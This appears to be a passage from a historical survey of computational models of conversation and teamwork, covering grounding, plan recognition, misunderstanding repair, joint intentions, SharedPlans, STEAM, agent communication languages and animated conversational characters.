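This makes recognising purposes the hard part, and Grosz and Sidner mostly left it to future research. They argued that nobody could write a complete list of possible purposes for a program to choose from. A purpose may also become clear very late. In one of their examples, an essay from a textbook on the dangers of the cinema, the main point appears only in the last sentence. Grosz and Sidner conjectured that readers manage with a rough version of it until then. They also could not yet explain how satisfying one person's intentions helps to satisfy another's,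 which they later tried to do with SharedPlans.

There was little evidence that people divide conversations in the same way. Grosz and Sidner cite an informal report from William Mann, who had asked several people to segment a set of dialogues. The participants agreed on most of the segmentation but differed about utterances at the boundaries.

### Plans about plans

Grosz and Sidner pointed out that the plan for a task doesn't provide the structure of the conversation about it. A plan for removing a flywheel includes loosening the screws and pulling off the wheel, and perhaps finding the screws and a tool. It has no step for what to do if one of the screws can't be found, which is what segment 2 is about.

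Diane Litman and James Allen had met the same difficulty at the University of Rochester. Their 1984 paper, *A Plan Recognition Model for Clarification Subdialogues*, reported that programs inferring a speaker's plan worked well when the conversation kept close to the task but had trouble when people asked for clarification or changed the topic. To solve this, Litman and Allen added metaplans, which are plans about other plans. One metaplan introduces a plan, another continues it, and another clarifies it. They developed this approach further in a 1987 paper.

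In the flywheel example, "Where's the other one?" would be a step in a metaplan for clarifying the plan to remove the wheel. The program can pause the job, deal with the question, and then resume the job, without having to fit the question among the job's steps.

Litman (1985), in *Plan Recognition and Discourse Analysis*, reported implementing the part that recognises plans. McRoy and Hirst (1995), in *The Repair of Speech Act Misunderstandings by Abductive Inference*, pointed out that the extra flexibility gave each utterance more possible explanations, so Litman needed more heuristics to choose between them, based on cue words, expectations and default preferences. One of her heuristics was to stop inferring whenever the program could not resolve an ambiguity.

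In 1991, Lynn Lambert and Sandra Carberry added a level between the conversation and the task, for deciding how to do the task. When the apprentice asks whether there is another tool he could use, for example, asking is an action in the conversation, choosing a tool is problem-solving, and loosening the screws is the task itself. Lambert and Carberry's rules were specific enough to make many of the heuristics unnecessary. McRoy and Hirst thought this sacrificed generality, because the method for recognising goals was tied to Carberry's own implementation.

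### Checking that the other person has understood

When the apprentice asks where the second setscrew is, the expert answers, "On the hub of the flywheel." The answer is correct but useless, because the apprentice is looking at a different wheel. They sort it out only after several more exchanges and a request that he show what he is doing.

The psychologists Herbert Clark and Edward Schaefer thought that most theories of conversation wrongly assumed that whatever a speaker says becomes shared knowledge as soon as it is said. Their paper *Contributing to Discourse* (1989) credited a few theories, including Grosz and Sidner's and Litman and Allen's, with the milder assumption that this happens unless there is some sign of trouble. Clark and Schaefer argued that the absence of trouble was not enough, because people also look for positive evidence that the other person has understood. They called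 this process grounding. It is complete when both parties believe that the listener has understood "to a criterion sufficient for current purposes".

Clark and Schaefer analyse an exchange from a large collection of secretly recorded British conversations. One man asks another, "how much does Norman get off", and the other says "pardon". The first repeats the question, and the second replies, "oh, only Friday and Monday". In their analysis, the first man hadn't succeeded in asking his question when he first uttered it, or even when he repeated it. With "oh", the second man claims to understand, and he backs up the claim by giving the right kind of answer. If he had replied "about six hundred pounds a month", he would have shown that he had taken the question to be about money.

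Clark and Schaefer therefore divide each contribution into a presentation, in which the speaker offers an utterance, and an acceptance, in which the listener gives evidence of having understood it. From weakest to strongest, the listener can:

1. go on paying attention,
2. start on a relevant next contribution, such as an answer,
3. nod or say "uh huh",
4. demonstrate what he took the speaker to mean, for instance with a paraphrase,
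5. repeat the speaker's words.

The other person has to understand an acceptance too, so the exchange of acceptances could go on for ever. Clark and Schaefer answered that each acceptance needs weaker evidence than the one before. In one of their recordings, a speaker gives a book's number as "F six two", and the listener repeats it. The speaker says "yes" to the repetition, and the listener accepts the "yes" simply by moving on to "thanks very much".

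### Rules for tracking what has been understood

According to Traum's *Computational Models of Grounding in Collaborative Systems*, the main formal theories of cooperation depend on mutual belief, but few of their builders had explained how conversation produces it. Most builders of dialogue programs assumed that it came about automatically. Traum also cites a proof that no number of acknowledgements can guarantee perfect mutual belief if messages may get lost, so a program has to work with less than perfect mutual belief.

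He admired Clark and Schaefer's account but found that a program could not use it in the middle of a conversation. Suppose a user says, "Move the boxcar to Corning". If the user adds "and load it with oranges" before the system says "ok", both utterances form one presentation. If the system says "ok" in between, they form two. The first utterance is the same in both cases, so the system can't know whether the presentation is over until one of them does something else, but it has to decide whether to speak before then.

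Traum's solution, the subject of his thesis, *A Computational Theory of Grounding in Natural Language Conversation* (1994), was to give each utterance its own function straight away. An utterance can start a unit of content, continue it, acknowledge it, repair it, request a repair, request an acknowledgement, or cancel the unit. After each of these acts the unit is in one of seven states. The initiator is whoever started the unit, and the responder is the other person:

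| State | What the unit still needs |
|---|---|
| S | a first utterance |
| 1 | acknowledgement by the responder |
| 2 | repair by the initiator, then acknowledgement by the responder |
| 3 | acknowledgement by the initiator |
| 4 | repair by the responder, then acknowledgement by the initiator |
| F | nothing, because the program treats it as understood |
| D | nothing, because the speakers have given up on it |

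The question about Norman would start a unit and move it from state S to state 1. "Pardon" requests a repair and moves the unit to state 2, the repetition returns it to state 1, and "oh" moves it to state F. In the boxcar example, "Move the boxcar to Corning" leads to state 1 regardless of what comes next. "And load it with oranges" continues the open unit unless the system has already said "ok", in which case it starts a new one.

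Traum's rules stipulate that an acknowledgement needs no acknowledgement of its own, which avoids an endless regress. State F is only the program's best guess that the unit has been understood, and a later repair can reopen the unit. The rules were part of the dialogue manager of TRAINS, a system that planned rail freight with its user.

Traum himself listed several weaknesses in his model. It doesn't allow a unit to be partly understood. If a listener repeats what the speaker has just said, the repetition could be an acknowledgement, a correction or a request for confirmation, and each leads to a different state.

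The rules also fit speech better than other media. In spoken problem-solving dialogues collected for TRAINS, partners gave some grounding response to over 93% of substantive turns. When people solved a mystery together by typing in a virtual world with a shared whiteboard, they gave one to only 41% of messages. To explain this, Traum proposed that people weigh the value of each act of grounding, which is roughly the importance of getting the content understood, times the improvement the act would bring, divided by the effort it takes. He left open whether a program needs an explicit model of grounding or whether builders could simply design it to give sensible feedback.

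### A question mistaken for an announcement

All of this helps when a listener knows that he hasn't understood. Repair is harder when he is confident in a wrong interpretation. In *Misunderstanding and the negotiation of meaning* (1993), Susan McRoy and Graeme Hirst observed that most computational accounts assumed listeners never revise an interpretation. They wanted a program that could revise its own interpretations.

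Their main example comes from a transcript published in 1976. A mother asks Russ, "Do you know who's going to that meeting?" Russ says, "Who?", and she replies that she doesn't know. Russ then says, "Oh," and tells her it is probably Mrs. McOwen, Mrs. Cadry and some of the teachers.

Russ already knew the answer. He had taken his mother's question as a "pretelling", the lead-in to an announcement, and had prompted her to continue. When she said that she didn't know, he realised that she had been asking him.

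To reproduce this, McRoy and Hirst gave their program two kinds of convention. Each speech act expresses certain attitudes, and each creates an expectation about the reply:

| Act | What the speaker expresses | Expected reply |
|---|---|---|
| Pretelling who is going | that she knows who is going, knows better than the hearer, and intends to tell him | asking who |
| Asking who is going | that she doesn't know, wants to know, and wants the hearer to tell her | saying who, or saying that one doesn't know |

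The program interprets utterances by abduction, or inference to the best explanation. If *T* is what it knows about language and the conversation so far, and *G* is the utterance it has just received, it looks for a set of assumptions *A* such that

*T* ∪ *A* implies *G*, and *T* ∪ *A* contains no contradiction.

The program gives the highest priority to assumptions about what the speakers have already expressed, then to expected replies, and then to unexpected moves and misunderstandings. It assumes a misunderstanding only if it can't find a coherent reading of the new utterance.

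In the role of Russ, it reasons as follows:

1. His mother's sentence could be a pretelling, a request for the names or a literal yes/no question. Russ believes that he knows who is going but that she knows better, so a pretelling makes sense, and he assumes that she wants him to ask "Who?"
2. Asking is the expected reply to a pretelling, so he asks. He needn't actually want to know.
3. "I don't know" expresses that she doesn't know who is going, but a pretelling expresses that she does. The two conflict, so her reply cannot be a coherent next move.
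4. The same opening words could have been a request for the names. Russ therefore assumes that he mistook a request for a pretelling.
5. He reconstructs the conversation with a request as its first turn. The expected reply is to say who is going, which he is able to do.

Conversation analysts call this a fourth-turn repair. Russ's mother may never notice the misunderstanding, because from her point of view she asked a question, Russ asked one back, and he eventually answered hers.

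The program could also play the part of a speaker who discovers that someone else has misunderstood. In McRoy and Hirst's example of this kind of repair, one person asks, "Where do you do this?" and gets the answer, "To make the crops grow." The questioner replies, "I said where do you do it."

### Why start from expectations?

McRoy and Hirst objected that Allen and Perrault's method of inferring the goals behind an utterance has no obvious stopping point. Someone who says "I don't have a pencil" may be informing the hearer, asking for a pencil or failing to complete a questionnaire. If the questionnaire is for a driving licence, and the speaker wants the licence in order to drive to California, the remark could count as an incomplete attempt to get to California.

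Allowing for misunderstandings gives the listener more interpretations to consider, because he can no longer discard those that seem inconsistent. McRoy and Hirst limited the search by starting from the reply the listener would expect by convention and asking what would explain any departure from it. They noted that the obligations in Traum and Allen's later work serve much the same purpose. Traum's grounding rules could carry out a requested repair but did not determine when a listener should start one without being asked.

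McRoy and Hirst's program also did not use mutual belief. It kept a tree of what each speaker had expressed, separate from what they believed. A repair added a new branch, so the program could withdraw an interpretation but still keep a record of it.

### How far the program went

McRoy and Hirst implemented the model, and two copies of the program could hold a conversation with each other. Their evidence was two worked examples of repair, the meeting exchange and a third-turn repair. The program took a logical formula for each sentence as input instead of the English itself. One such formula represented a request that Russ tell his mother whether he knows who is going.

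The program also relied on the person running it when the first sentence had several possible readings. It suggested one, and that person decided whether to accept it. In the published run, the person accepted the reading of the sentence as a pretelling. The run therefore shows how a listener can recover from a wrong reading, but not why Russ chose that reading.

The program had only six conventions, each pairing a speech act with its expected reply, and it could repair only one kind of error, in which a listener mistakes one speech act for another. It would not have helped the apprentice, who knew that the expert was answering his question but was looking at the wrong wheel.

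Other systems made little use of such methods in the following years. In *Retroactive Recognition of Interleaved Plans for Natural Language Dialogue*, Blaylock (2001) found that most programs that inferred users' plans still had no specific strategy for recovering from wrong guesses, which he considered inevitable. Most also could not follow a user who switched back and forth between plans.

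## How was cooperation between agents written as rules?

The expert and the apprentice with the flywheel are doing one job together. When Barbara Grosz and Candace Sidner tried to represent what such a pair intends, they started with planning methods developed for a single agent, i.e. a person, program or robot that acts on its own beliefs and goals. They concluded that the pair's intentions could not be represented as a sum of single-agent plans. In *Smart Enough to Talk With Us?* (2018), Grosz recalled that several planning researchers had told them to "just think harder", and that some of these researchers later built their own models of teamwork.

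Cohen and Levesque (1991), in *Teamwork*, made the same point with cars. Drivers in ordinary traffic act at the same time and coordinate through signs and the rules of the road, but they aren't a team, even if two of them happen to follow the same route. Drivers who agree to travel as a convoy are a team, and the difficulty is defining what distinguishes them from the others.

### Why two good intentions don't make a convoy

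An obvious answer is that each driver intends to do his part as long as the other does, and that both know this. Levesque, Cohen and Nunes (1990), in *On Acting Together*, attributed this view to Grosz and Sidner, among others, and tried to show that it fails. Suppose Anna is leading Sam home, and he will follow her until he knows the way:

- Anna realises that she doesn't know where Sam lives. She can no longer intend to lead him there, and nothing in the agreement stops her from speeding off.
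- Sam recognises the road. For him the goal is achieved, so he pulls over to enjoy the scenery, and Anna has no idea why.
- Anna makes a turn that Sam doesn't expect. He wrongly concludes that she is lost and makes other plans.
- Sam's car breaks down. He hesitates to pull over, in case Anna thinks he now knows the way and drives on.

In the last two cases both drivers are considerate and neither has given up. The convoy breaks up simply because each knows the other could drop out without saying so.

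### Commitment in symbols

Levesque and colleagues began with a single agent *x* who is committed to making *p* true for some reason *q*. They wrote BEL for belief and GOAL for wanting. ◇*p* means that *p* will be true at some time, □*p* that it will be true from now on, ∧ "and", ∨ "or" and ¬ "not". A persistent goal is then

PGOAL(*x*, *p*, *q*) = BEL(*x*, ¬*p*) ∧ GOAL(*x*, ◇*p*) ∧ UNTIL [BEL(*x*, *p*) ∨ BEL(*x*, □¬*p*) ∨ BEL(*x*, ¬*q*)] GOAL(*x*, ◇*p*)

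In words, the agent *x* believes that *p* is false now and wants it to become true. The agent keeps wanting this until it believes that *p* is true, that *p* will never be true, or that its reason for wanting this no longer holds.

A definition of individual commitment can't be extended to a team of two just by replacing belief with mutual belief throughout, because either member may find something out privately. Suppose Anna discovers that the goal is impossible and Sam hasn't heard yet. Anna has to stop wanting it, but the definition says that both must go on wanting it until they mutually believe it is impossible. So by this definition they were never jointly committed in the first place. Letting the goal lapse as soon as mutual belief fails would be no better, because any doubt about the other person would then end the agreement.

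Levesque and colleagues therefore asked for less. An agent has a "weak goal" that *p* if one of three things holds:

1. He doesn't believe that *p* is true yet, and he wants it to become true.
2. He believes that *p* is true, and he wants this to become mutual belief.
3. He believes that *p* can never be true, and he wants this to become mutual belief.

With MB for mutual belief, the joint persistent goal of *x* and *y* is

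JPG(*x*, *y*, *p*, *q*) = MB(*x*, *y*, ¬*p*) ∧ MG(*x*, *y*, *p*) ∧ UNTIL [MB(*x*, *y*, *p*) ∨ MB(*x*, *y*, □¬*p*) ∨ MB(*x*, *y*, ¬*q*)] WMG(*x*, *y*, *p*)

MG means that the agents mutually believe they both want *p*, and WMG means that they mutually believe they both have at least the weak goal. So the agents start out wanting the same thing and knowing it. Until they agree that *p* has happened, can't happen or no longer matters, each can count on the other either to be working on it or to be trying to report its status.

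### The duty to tell

The definition doesn't mention communication, but a duty to communicate follows from it. Suppose Anna and Sam are jointly committed to getting him home, and Anna discovers that she can't do it:

1. She believes that the goal is impossible, so she no longer wants it, and the joint persistent goal no longer holds.
2. Sam doesn't know this. They don't yet mutually believe that the goal is impossible, so the UNTIL clause still binds her to the weak goal.
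3. She doesn't want the goal and doesn't believe it has been achieved, which rules out the first two forms of weak goal.
4. Only the third form is left, so she must want them both to believe that the goal is impossible. She must go on wanting this until they do.

Normally she would have to tell him. By the same argument, Sam has to signal once he knows his way. The 1990 definition of a weak goal covers only success and impossibility. Tambe's *Towards Flexible Teamwork* used a later version, in which an agent who finds that the goal has become irrelevant (that *q* is false) must make this known too.

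A joint intention is a joint persistent goal to carry out an action while mutually believing, throughout, that they are doing it. This definition predicts that partners will say "ready" at the start and "uh-huh" along the way, which gives a reason for some of the signals that Clark and Schaefer had catalogued. It doesn't commit either partner to doing his share if the other can't do his. If two people jointly intend to lift a piano and one of them can't, the other needn't try to lift his end.

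Levesque and colleagues argued that it makes sense to keep working even when your partner might be about to call off the task, because he is committed to telling you if the work becomes pointless, and a team whose members quit at the first suspicion would achieve nothing. They admitted that this requires trust. If one partner merely suspects the other's motives, there is no mutual belief and hence no joint commitment, whatever the other thinks. They also assumed that partners can always reach mutual belief eventually, although messages can get lost. An expiry date written into *q*, the condition on which the commitment depends, would release a partner who can't get through.

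### SharedPlans

Grosz and Sidner published their alternative, the SharedPlan, for two agents in 1990. In 1996, Grosz and Sarit Kraus extended it to groups of any size and to more complicated actions. It relies on each member's own intentions rather than a joint state of mind. Members have ordinary intentions to act, and also intentions *that* something should happen, which can concern a teammate's action or the whole group's. Grosz's summary lists five requirements for collaboration, and the table illustrates each with two imaginary mechanics removing a flywheel from a shaft.

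| Requirement | What can happen without it |
|---|---|
| Each member commits to the group's doing the job | One mechanic goes home and leaves the other waiting |
| They agree on a "recipe", a way of doing it, at least in outline | One loosens the screws to pull off the wheel, while the other tightens them to lift out wheel and shaft together |
| They agree who does which part, given what each is able to do | Each expects the other to fetch the wheelpuller |
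| Each commits to the parts assigned to him | One agrees to fetch it, then starts on a different job |
| They commit to each other's success | One watches the other struggle with a tool that he knows how to use |

A full SharedPlan meets all these requirements, but teams rarely have one in practice. They usually have a partial SharedPlan, with a sketchy recipe or some jobs unassigned, and talk to fill the gaps. A mechanic has to believe that his partner has some way of doing the partner's job, but he doesn't need to know how the partner will do it.

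Karen Lochbaum used this to explain why conversations about a task are structured as they are. When the apprentice asks how to remove the flywheel, he lacks a recipe, and nobody can properly commit to an action he doesn't know how to perform. He and the expert therefore form a smaller SharedPlan for him to learn how, and their next few utterances are part of it. Litman and Allen had needed a special metaplan for such questions, but Lochbaum could derive them from the requirements of collaboration. However, her method needed detailed knowledge of the plans and recipes for a task, which Grosz pointed out that dialogue systems typically lack.

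The two theories differ most over when to speak. When a mechanic working with a partner loosens the last screw, joint intentions require him to say so because a joint goal has been achieved. Under SharedPlans, he has to reason that he intends the pair to pull off the wheel next, and that they can't do this together until both know the screws are loose. This reasoning takes longer, but it also covers news that doesn't end any task, such as a damaged thread that will matter later. Joint intentions also don't by themselves make a team agree on a method.

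### Controllers that failed to pass on the news

Levesque and colleagues left open how to put their theory into a program. Nick Jennings worked on this because his existing programs were failing. His system GRATE let several control programs work together, and he applied it to finding faults in an electricity network and diagnosing problems in a particle accelerator. Jennings reports in *Coordination Through Joint Intentions in Industrial Multi-Agent Systems* that GRATE worked until something unexpected happened. Then some agents carried on with a task that another agent had information showing was obsolete. Others dropped a request when something more important came up, without informing the agent that had made it, or waited for results from a task that another agent had abandoned.

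These are Anna and Sam's problems in an industrial plant. Jennings wrote rules based on joint intentions but extended the commitment from the goal to the agreed way of reaching it. An agent could give up if:

- the goal had been met, could never be met, or had lost its motivation;
- the result of a step was already available;
- the agreed steps didn't produce the desired result;
- one of the steps was impossible, or somebody had failed to carry it out.

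In each case the agent had to inform the others, so that the team could decide whether the rest of the plan was still worth pursuing.

Jennings compared these agents with two other communities, one whose agents had only individual intentions and one whose agents formed joint intentions but stopped work without telling each other when the plan failed. The agents that informed each other behaved significantly more coherently, especially when conditions changed quickly, and the coordination took negligible extra processing. Since the agents that stopped without telling each other also had joint intentions, the comparison suggests that reporting failures helps beyond the effect of having joint intentions. Jennings gives no figures in this account, so the size of the difference isn't clear.

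### Helicopter pilots that wouldn't leave anyone behind

Milind Tambe came to the theory in much the same way. At the University of Southern California, he was building simulated helicopter pilots for military training exercises. At first he gave them hand-written coordination plans, such as one requiring a scout to report back after inspecting a battle position. These plans worked well enough for two or three pilots, but they kept failing in larger exercises in 1995 and 1996, and he had to add another special rule for each failure.

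He replaced these plans with STEAM, a set of 283 general rules about teamwork. The main change was to mark some actions as belonging to a team. A team action starts only when every member has confirmed a commitment to it, and a pilot that finds a reason to end it has to tell the others first. The rules also record how a team action depends on its members' roles, so that the pilots can work out when a loss makes it impossible. Tambe lists nine of the earlier failures, including these four:

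| What went wrong | What STEAM's rules do |
|---|---|
| The commander broke off the fighting and flew home alone | He must first make sure that the whole company knows the engagement is over |
| One pilot dealt with its orders early and set off by itself | No one starts the mission until all have committed to it |
| A scout crashed, and the company waited indefinitely for its report | The company infers that it can't go on and returns to base |
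| The orders assigned no one to scout, and again the company waited | Another group that is able to scout volunteers |

Tambe took the commitments from joint intentions theory. He took from SharedPlans the idea that a team must agree on each step as well as on the overall goal, so he built a hierarchy of joint intentions. He also let the programmer declare what information a later task needs. For example, a pilot that sees an enemy tank tells the others to abandon the current route and gives them the tank's position so they can avoid it.

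Reporting everything would have swamped the radio and could have given the company away. STEAM's pilots therefore speak only if

τ × *C*mt > *C*c

where τ is the probability that the others don't already know, *C*mt is the penalty if the team falls out of step, and *C*c is the cost of the message. In clear weather everyone can see that the company has passed a landmark, and little depends on it, so nobody mentions it. The others have probably seen an enemy tank too, but the penalty is so high that it is worth reporting anyway.

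To test this rule, Tambe compared a STEAM team, which followed it, with a "cautious" team that always communicated and a "reckless" one that sent messages only when the penalty was high. The cautious team completed its missions but sent 10 to 20 times as many messages or more, and with more than six or seven pilots the simulation could no longer run in real time. In one attack mission, the reckless team got stuck on the way to the battle. In a transport mission, it managed with one or two messages, fewer than the STEAM team needed, but it performed inappropriately when Tambe made some of the helicopters arrive late. The STEAM team coped with all these variations and sent more messages when visibility was poor.

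The teams took part in about ten large exercises, and the human pilots who had set their missions judged them favourably. STEAM also carried over to other tasks, unlike SHRDLU's techniques. The transport mission used all 283 rules and added none for coordination. A simulated football team used only 110, partly because its players had trouble recognising what the others were doing. The nine failures are weaker evidence, because Tambe designed STEAM with them in mind. People also had to supply the costs, as "low", "medium" or "high", and most of the knowledge about flying. General knowledge about teamwork made up less than a fifth of each attack pilot's 1,575 rules.

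### When it pays to say what the other person knows

Under Tambe's rule, a pilot never tells its teammates something they certainly know, because τ is then zero. People do say things their listeners already know, although most work on dialogue assumed otherwise. In 55 calls to a radio programme about personal finance, roughly 12% of the utterances repeated or followed from something already said. Walker gives a simpler example in *The Effect of Resource Limits and Task Complexity on Collaborative Planning in Dialogue*. On the way to work, one person suggests walking along Walnut Street and adds, "It's shorter", which the other already knows.

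Marilyn Walker's explanation was that people can know something without having it in mind. To test it she built Design-World, in which two simulated agents negotiate how to furnish a two-room house. Each has twelve pieces of furniture worth between 10 and 56 points, and either can reject the other's proposals. An agent stores facts along a random path through its memory and can retrieve only those within a set distance of where it currently is. As a result, it recalls recent and repeated facts more easily. Walker scored each conversation as

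performance = quality of the plan − effort of both agents

where effort is the weighted total of messages, inferences and memory searches. She ran 200 conversations for each combination of task, way of talking and memory size. The table compares agents that gave reminders with agents that gave none, when talking and thinking cost nothing.

| Reminder | Task | Little memory | Medium | Ample |
|---|---|---|---|---|
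| What the proposed item is worth | Ordinary furnishing | no difference | no difference | no difference |
| What the proposed item is worth | Partners must choose items for the same reasons | helps | helps | helps |
| That an item is now used up | Ordinary furnishing | hurts | no difference | helps |
| That an item is now used up | One mistake ruins the whole plan | no difference | helps | helps |
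| An earlier choice that the new item matches | Matching pairs within a room | helps | no difference | no difference |
| An earlier choice that the new item matches | Matching pairs across two rooms | helps | helps | helps |

Walker had expected reminders to help agents with little memory most. In the ordinary task they didn't, because a reminder could push out facts the agent needed to think of other options. Reminders helped agents with ample memory in ways she hadn't predicted. These agents could remember so many old facts that they sometimes believed they still had furniture they had already used, and reminders helped correct this mistake. When matching items across rooms, each agent could see several possible pairs, and the reminder showed which one the partner meant.

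Penalties for sending messages and searching memory changed some of these results. When each message took 10 points off the score, mentioning an item's value made agents with little or ample memory do worse at the ordinary furnishing task. But it still helped agents with little or medium memory when partners had to choose for the same reasons. When the penalty for searching memory was high, mentioning the value helped agents with medium memory even in the ordinary task, because it saved them a search.

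Whether a remark is redundant depends on the listener's knowledge and memory, and on the task. The agents exchanged formulas in an artificial language and either always gave a particular reminder or never did. The simulations therefore show when repetition can help, but they don't show that the radio host repeated himself for that reason.

### Cooperation with and without a shared plan

Walker's agents could refuse, whereas the hearer in Cohen and Perrault's first operators wanted whatever he thought the speaker wanted. Mark d'Inverno, Michael Luck and Michael Wooldridge also treated cooperation as optional. Their paper *Cooperation Structures* (1997) formally specified how agents' goals and plans must be related for cooperation to occur. It drew on a framework by Luck and d'Inverno that separates using an agent, as one uses a calculator, from cooperating with an agent that has its own motivations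 and chooses to adopt another's goal.

In the early 1990s, the roboticist Maja Matarić showed that a group of robots could act together without a joint plan or any representation of one another's goals. Her group of about 20 small wheeled robots at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology had a few simple behaviours: wandering without collisions, following, gathering, spreading out and heading home. To spread out, for example, a robot moved away from any others that were too close. Combining these behaviours made the robots flock, and switching between them let the robots collect pucks and bring them home.

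A following rule could also keep Sam's car behind Anna's, and it is much simpler than a joint persistent goal, but it would not make Anna stop if Sam broke down. Matarić's approach suits jobs where the robots are interchangeable and losing one makes little difference. Tambe's helicopters had different roles, and the whole company could depend on a single scout, so its members needed a way to discover that the scout was missing and decide what to do.

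### Messages between programs from different builders

STEAM's pilots used their own message format, and Tambe noted that they might need a common language to communicate with agents built differently. Researchers had been working on such languages since the early 1990s. One was KQML, the Knowledge Query and Manipulation Language, which came out of a project funded by the US defence research agency. A KQML message has an outer layer that names a speech act, such as asking, telling or requesting an action, and gives the sender, the receiver, and the language and vocabulary of the content. A program can therefore identify a message as a question even if it can't interpret the content.

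The sender labels its own speech act, so the receiver avoids much of the work that Allen's railway clerk had to do. Traum, in *Speech Acts for Dialogue Agents*, observed that the rules for identifying an act are probably simpler in an artificial language, but that agents will want to perform roughly the same range of acts. The labels still need definitions, and KQML's early descriptions gave only informal ones, so two builders could use "tell" differently.

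The Foundation for Intelligent Physical Agents, a standards body founded in 1996, formally defined its language, FIPA ACL, in terms of belief and intention. The definitions resemble Cohen and Perrault's operators. To *inform* another agent that *p*, the sender must believe *p* and must not believe that the receiver already has a view on it. The intended effect is that the receiver comes to believe *p*.

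Munindar Singh objected in 1998 that nobody could check whether a program obeyed such a definition. Suppose a shop's program informs a customer's program that a camera is in stock. An observer would need to know what the shop's program believed to tell whether it used "inform" correctly. The shop is unlikely to reveal its code, and the code may contain nothing that clearly counts as a belief. This matters much more in a market where the programs belong to competitors than in a helicopter company with a single builder. Levesque and colleagues had already conceded that their theory offers no way to detect deception or to recognise a genuine commitment.

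Singh proposed defining messages by the public commitments they create. A commitment records who owes it, to whom, and what has to be true for it to be met. If a shop's program promises delivery by Friday, it owes the customer delivery by Friday, whatever it believes or intends. Anyone with the messages and the delivery record can check whether it met the commitment. Traum similarly argued that a well-formed sentence isn't enough to make a promise, and that the speaker must in some sense have taken on a commitment.

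The duty to tell is harder to enforce this way, because it begins when one agent learns something the others can't see. The delivery record shows that the camera came late, but not whether the shop's program already had information on Tuesday that it would be late.

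## How were animated characters made to converse face to face?

Programs label each KQML message as a question, a statement or a request, whereas people talking face to face label very little and constantly exchange glances, nods and gestures. Thórisson's *Communicative Humanoids* (1996) reproduces a transcript of three seconds of ordinary conversation. One person says "apparently?" and looks at the other, who immediately looks back. They nod together and then look away from each other, still nodding. The listener says only "Yeah right", and all of the listener's reactions come within a second.

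People use some of these signals to manage turns. A speaker who has finished tends to look at the listener, and one who wants to continue looks away. A listener's nod shows attention and is one of the kinds of evidence of understanding that Clark and Schaefer listed. Raised eyebrows or a wave of the hand can mark the most important word. A program that only exchanges text receives none of these signals, so it can't detect how the user is reacting to a long answer until the user replies.

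In the 1990s several groups built animated characters that conversed with speech, gaze, facial expression and gesture, which became known as embodied conversational agents. The groups wrote rules for producing these signals, and some also wrote rules for reading them.

### From the voice to the face

Animators at the time posed computer-generated faces by hand or copied an actor's movements. Pelachaud, Badler and Steedman (1990), in *Issues in Facial Animation*, proposed deriving the movements from the speaker's intonation instead. For example, someone who answers "What does Julia prefer?" with "Julia prefers popcorn" pauses slightly before "popcorn", which is the new information. Someone who gives the same sentence in answer to "Who prefers popcorn?" pauses after "Julia", which is now the new information. The accents also change, so the accompanying facial movements should too.

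The rules sorted facial movements by what sets them off:

| Kind of movement | When it occurs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Conversational signal | on an accented syllable or a stressed phrase | raised eyebrows |
| Punctuator | at a pause | a blink, or a smile if the speaker is happy |
| Regulator | when a turn begins, ends or might end | turning the head away at the start of a turn |
| Manipulator | when the body needs it | blinking to keep the eyes wet |
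| Affect display | while the speaker feels an emotion | eyebrows raised and drawn together in fear |

The program described each movement in the Facial Action Coding System, a notation that the psychologists Paul Ekman and Wallace Friesen based on the muscles of the face. It began with the muscle actions for the emotion the user had specified, added a mouth shape for each speech sound, and then worked out the other movements. It added blinks last. If the accents and pauses had not produced enough blinks, it added more, at shorter intervals for a frightened speaker than for a sad one.

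Mouth shapes were hard to animate because the lips prepare for later sounds. In the sequence "istrstry", the final vowel already affects the lip shape for the first "s", and the right shape can depend on a sound up to five places away. Pelachaud and colleagues wrote one rule that carried lip shapes forwards and another that carried them back. The program then checked whether each muscle had time to contract and relax between sounds, and blended neighbouring shapes if it didn't.

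In 1990 this was still partly a plan. The timings came from a recording of a person's voice, the regulators were unfinished, and the worked example with Julia covered only the lips. The group presented the approach at an animation conference in *Linguistic Issues in Facial Animation* (1991). The later journal article, *Generating Facial Expressions for Speech* (Pelachaud, 1996), reported a program that started from a representation of meaning, including what was new or contrasted, and chose both the accents and the movements that went with them.

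In *About the relationship between eyebrow movements and F0 variations*, Cavé, Guaïtella and colleagues (1996) recorded ten people reading aloud, answering questions and talking to an interviewer. Quick up-and-down eyebrow movements went with a rise in pitch in 71% of cases. This supports a link between the two, but not an automatic one, so a character whose eyebrows rose on every accent would be more regular than a person. The Pennsylvania group treated eyebrow movement partly as a matter of the speaker's personality. A persuasive speaker might raise the eyebrows at each accented word, while another might not.

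### One question, from plan to gesture

The same group, now with Justine Cassell, extended the rules to hand movements and to conversation between two characters. In *Animated Conversation* (1994), Cassell, Pelachaud and colleagues animated a bank teller called Gilbert and a customer called George, who wants fifty dollars. Each character was run by a copy of the same program with different knowledge, as in McRoy and Hirst's simulations. Because no live person took part, the program did not have to recognise speech or faces.

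A planner chose what the characters said. In a companion paper, *Modeling the Interaction between Speech and Gesture*, Cassell, Steedman and colleagues (1994) explain that it had one part for actions in the bank and another for the conversation needed to agree on those actions. The planner also kept a record of what was in focus, modelled on Grosz and Sidner's.

The rules for the hands used four types of gesture that psychologists had found in people's speech:

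| Gesture | When the rules call for it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Iconic | the word refers to something concrete | drawing a rectangle in the air for "check" |
| Metaphoric | the word is abstract but has a spatial image | forming a box with the hands for "account" |
| Deictic | the word refers to something one can point to | pointing at the floor for "this bank" |
| Beat | the word has no spatial content, or the thing is new to the conversation but known to the hearer | a small wave on "wait" |

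Gestures of the first three types occur only with new material, so a second mention of the cheque would normally get none. The program produced Gilbert's question "Do you have a blank check?" as follows:

1. Gilbert has adopted the goal of helping George get fifty dollars. The first planner breaks this down into smaller goals, one of which is to find out whether George has a blank cheque.
2. It passes that goal to the second planner, which chooses a question.
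3. The program puts the main stress on "check" and a weaker one on "blank", and makes the voice rise at the end.
4. The cheque is new to George, so the word should have a gesture. It is a concrete object, so the gesture should be iconic, and a dictionary of gestures supplies the outline of a rectangle.
5. A speech synthesiser returns the timing of every sound. Gilbert's hands start to move on "have", draw the outline on "check" and relax afterwards. The stress on "blank" adds a beat on top of this movement.
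6. The eyebrows rise on "check", and the eyes blink in the pause that follows. Gilbert looks at George during the question and glances up at its end.

If two gestures came close together, the program cut the first one short. For example, Gilbert tells George to have a cheque written for fifty dollars and offers to withdraw the money for him. Gilbert's writing gesture on "made out to you" begins 0.9 seconds into the sentence and his pulling gesture on "withdraw" begins at 1.9 seconds, so his hand drops only slightly before pulling back towards his chest.

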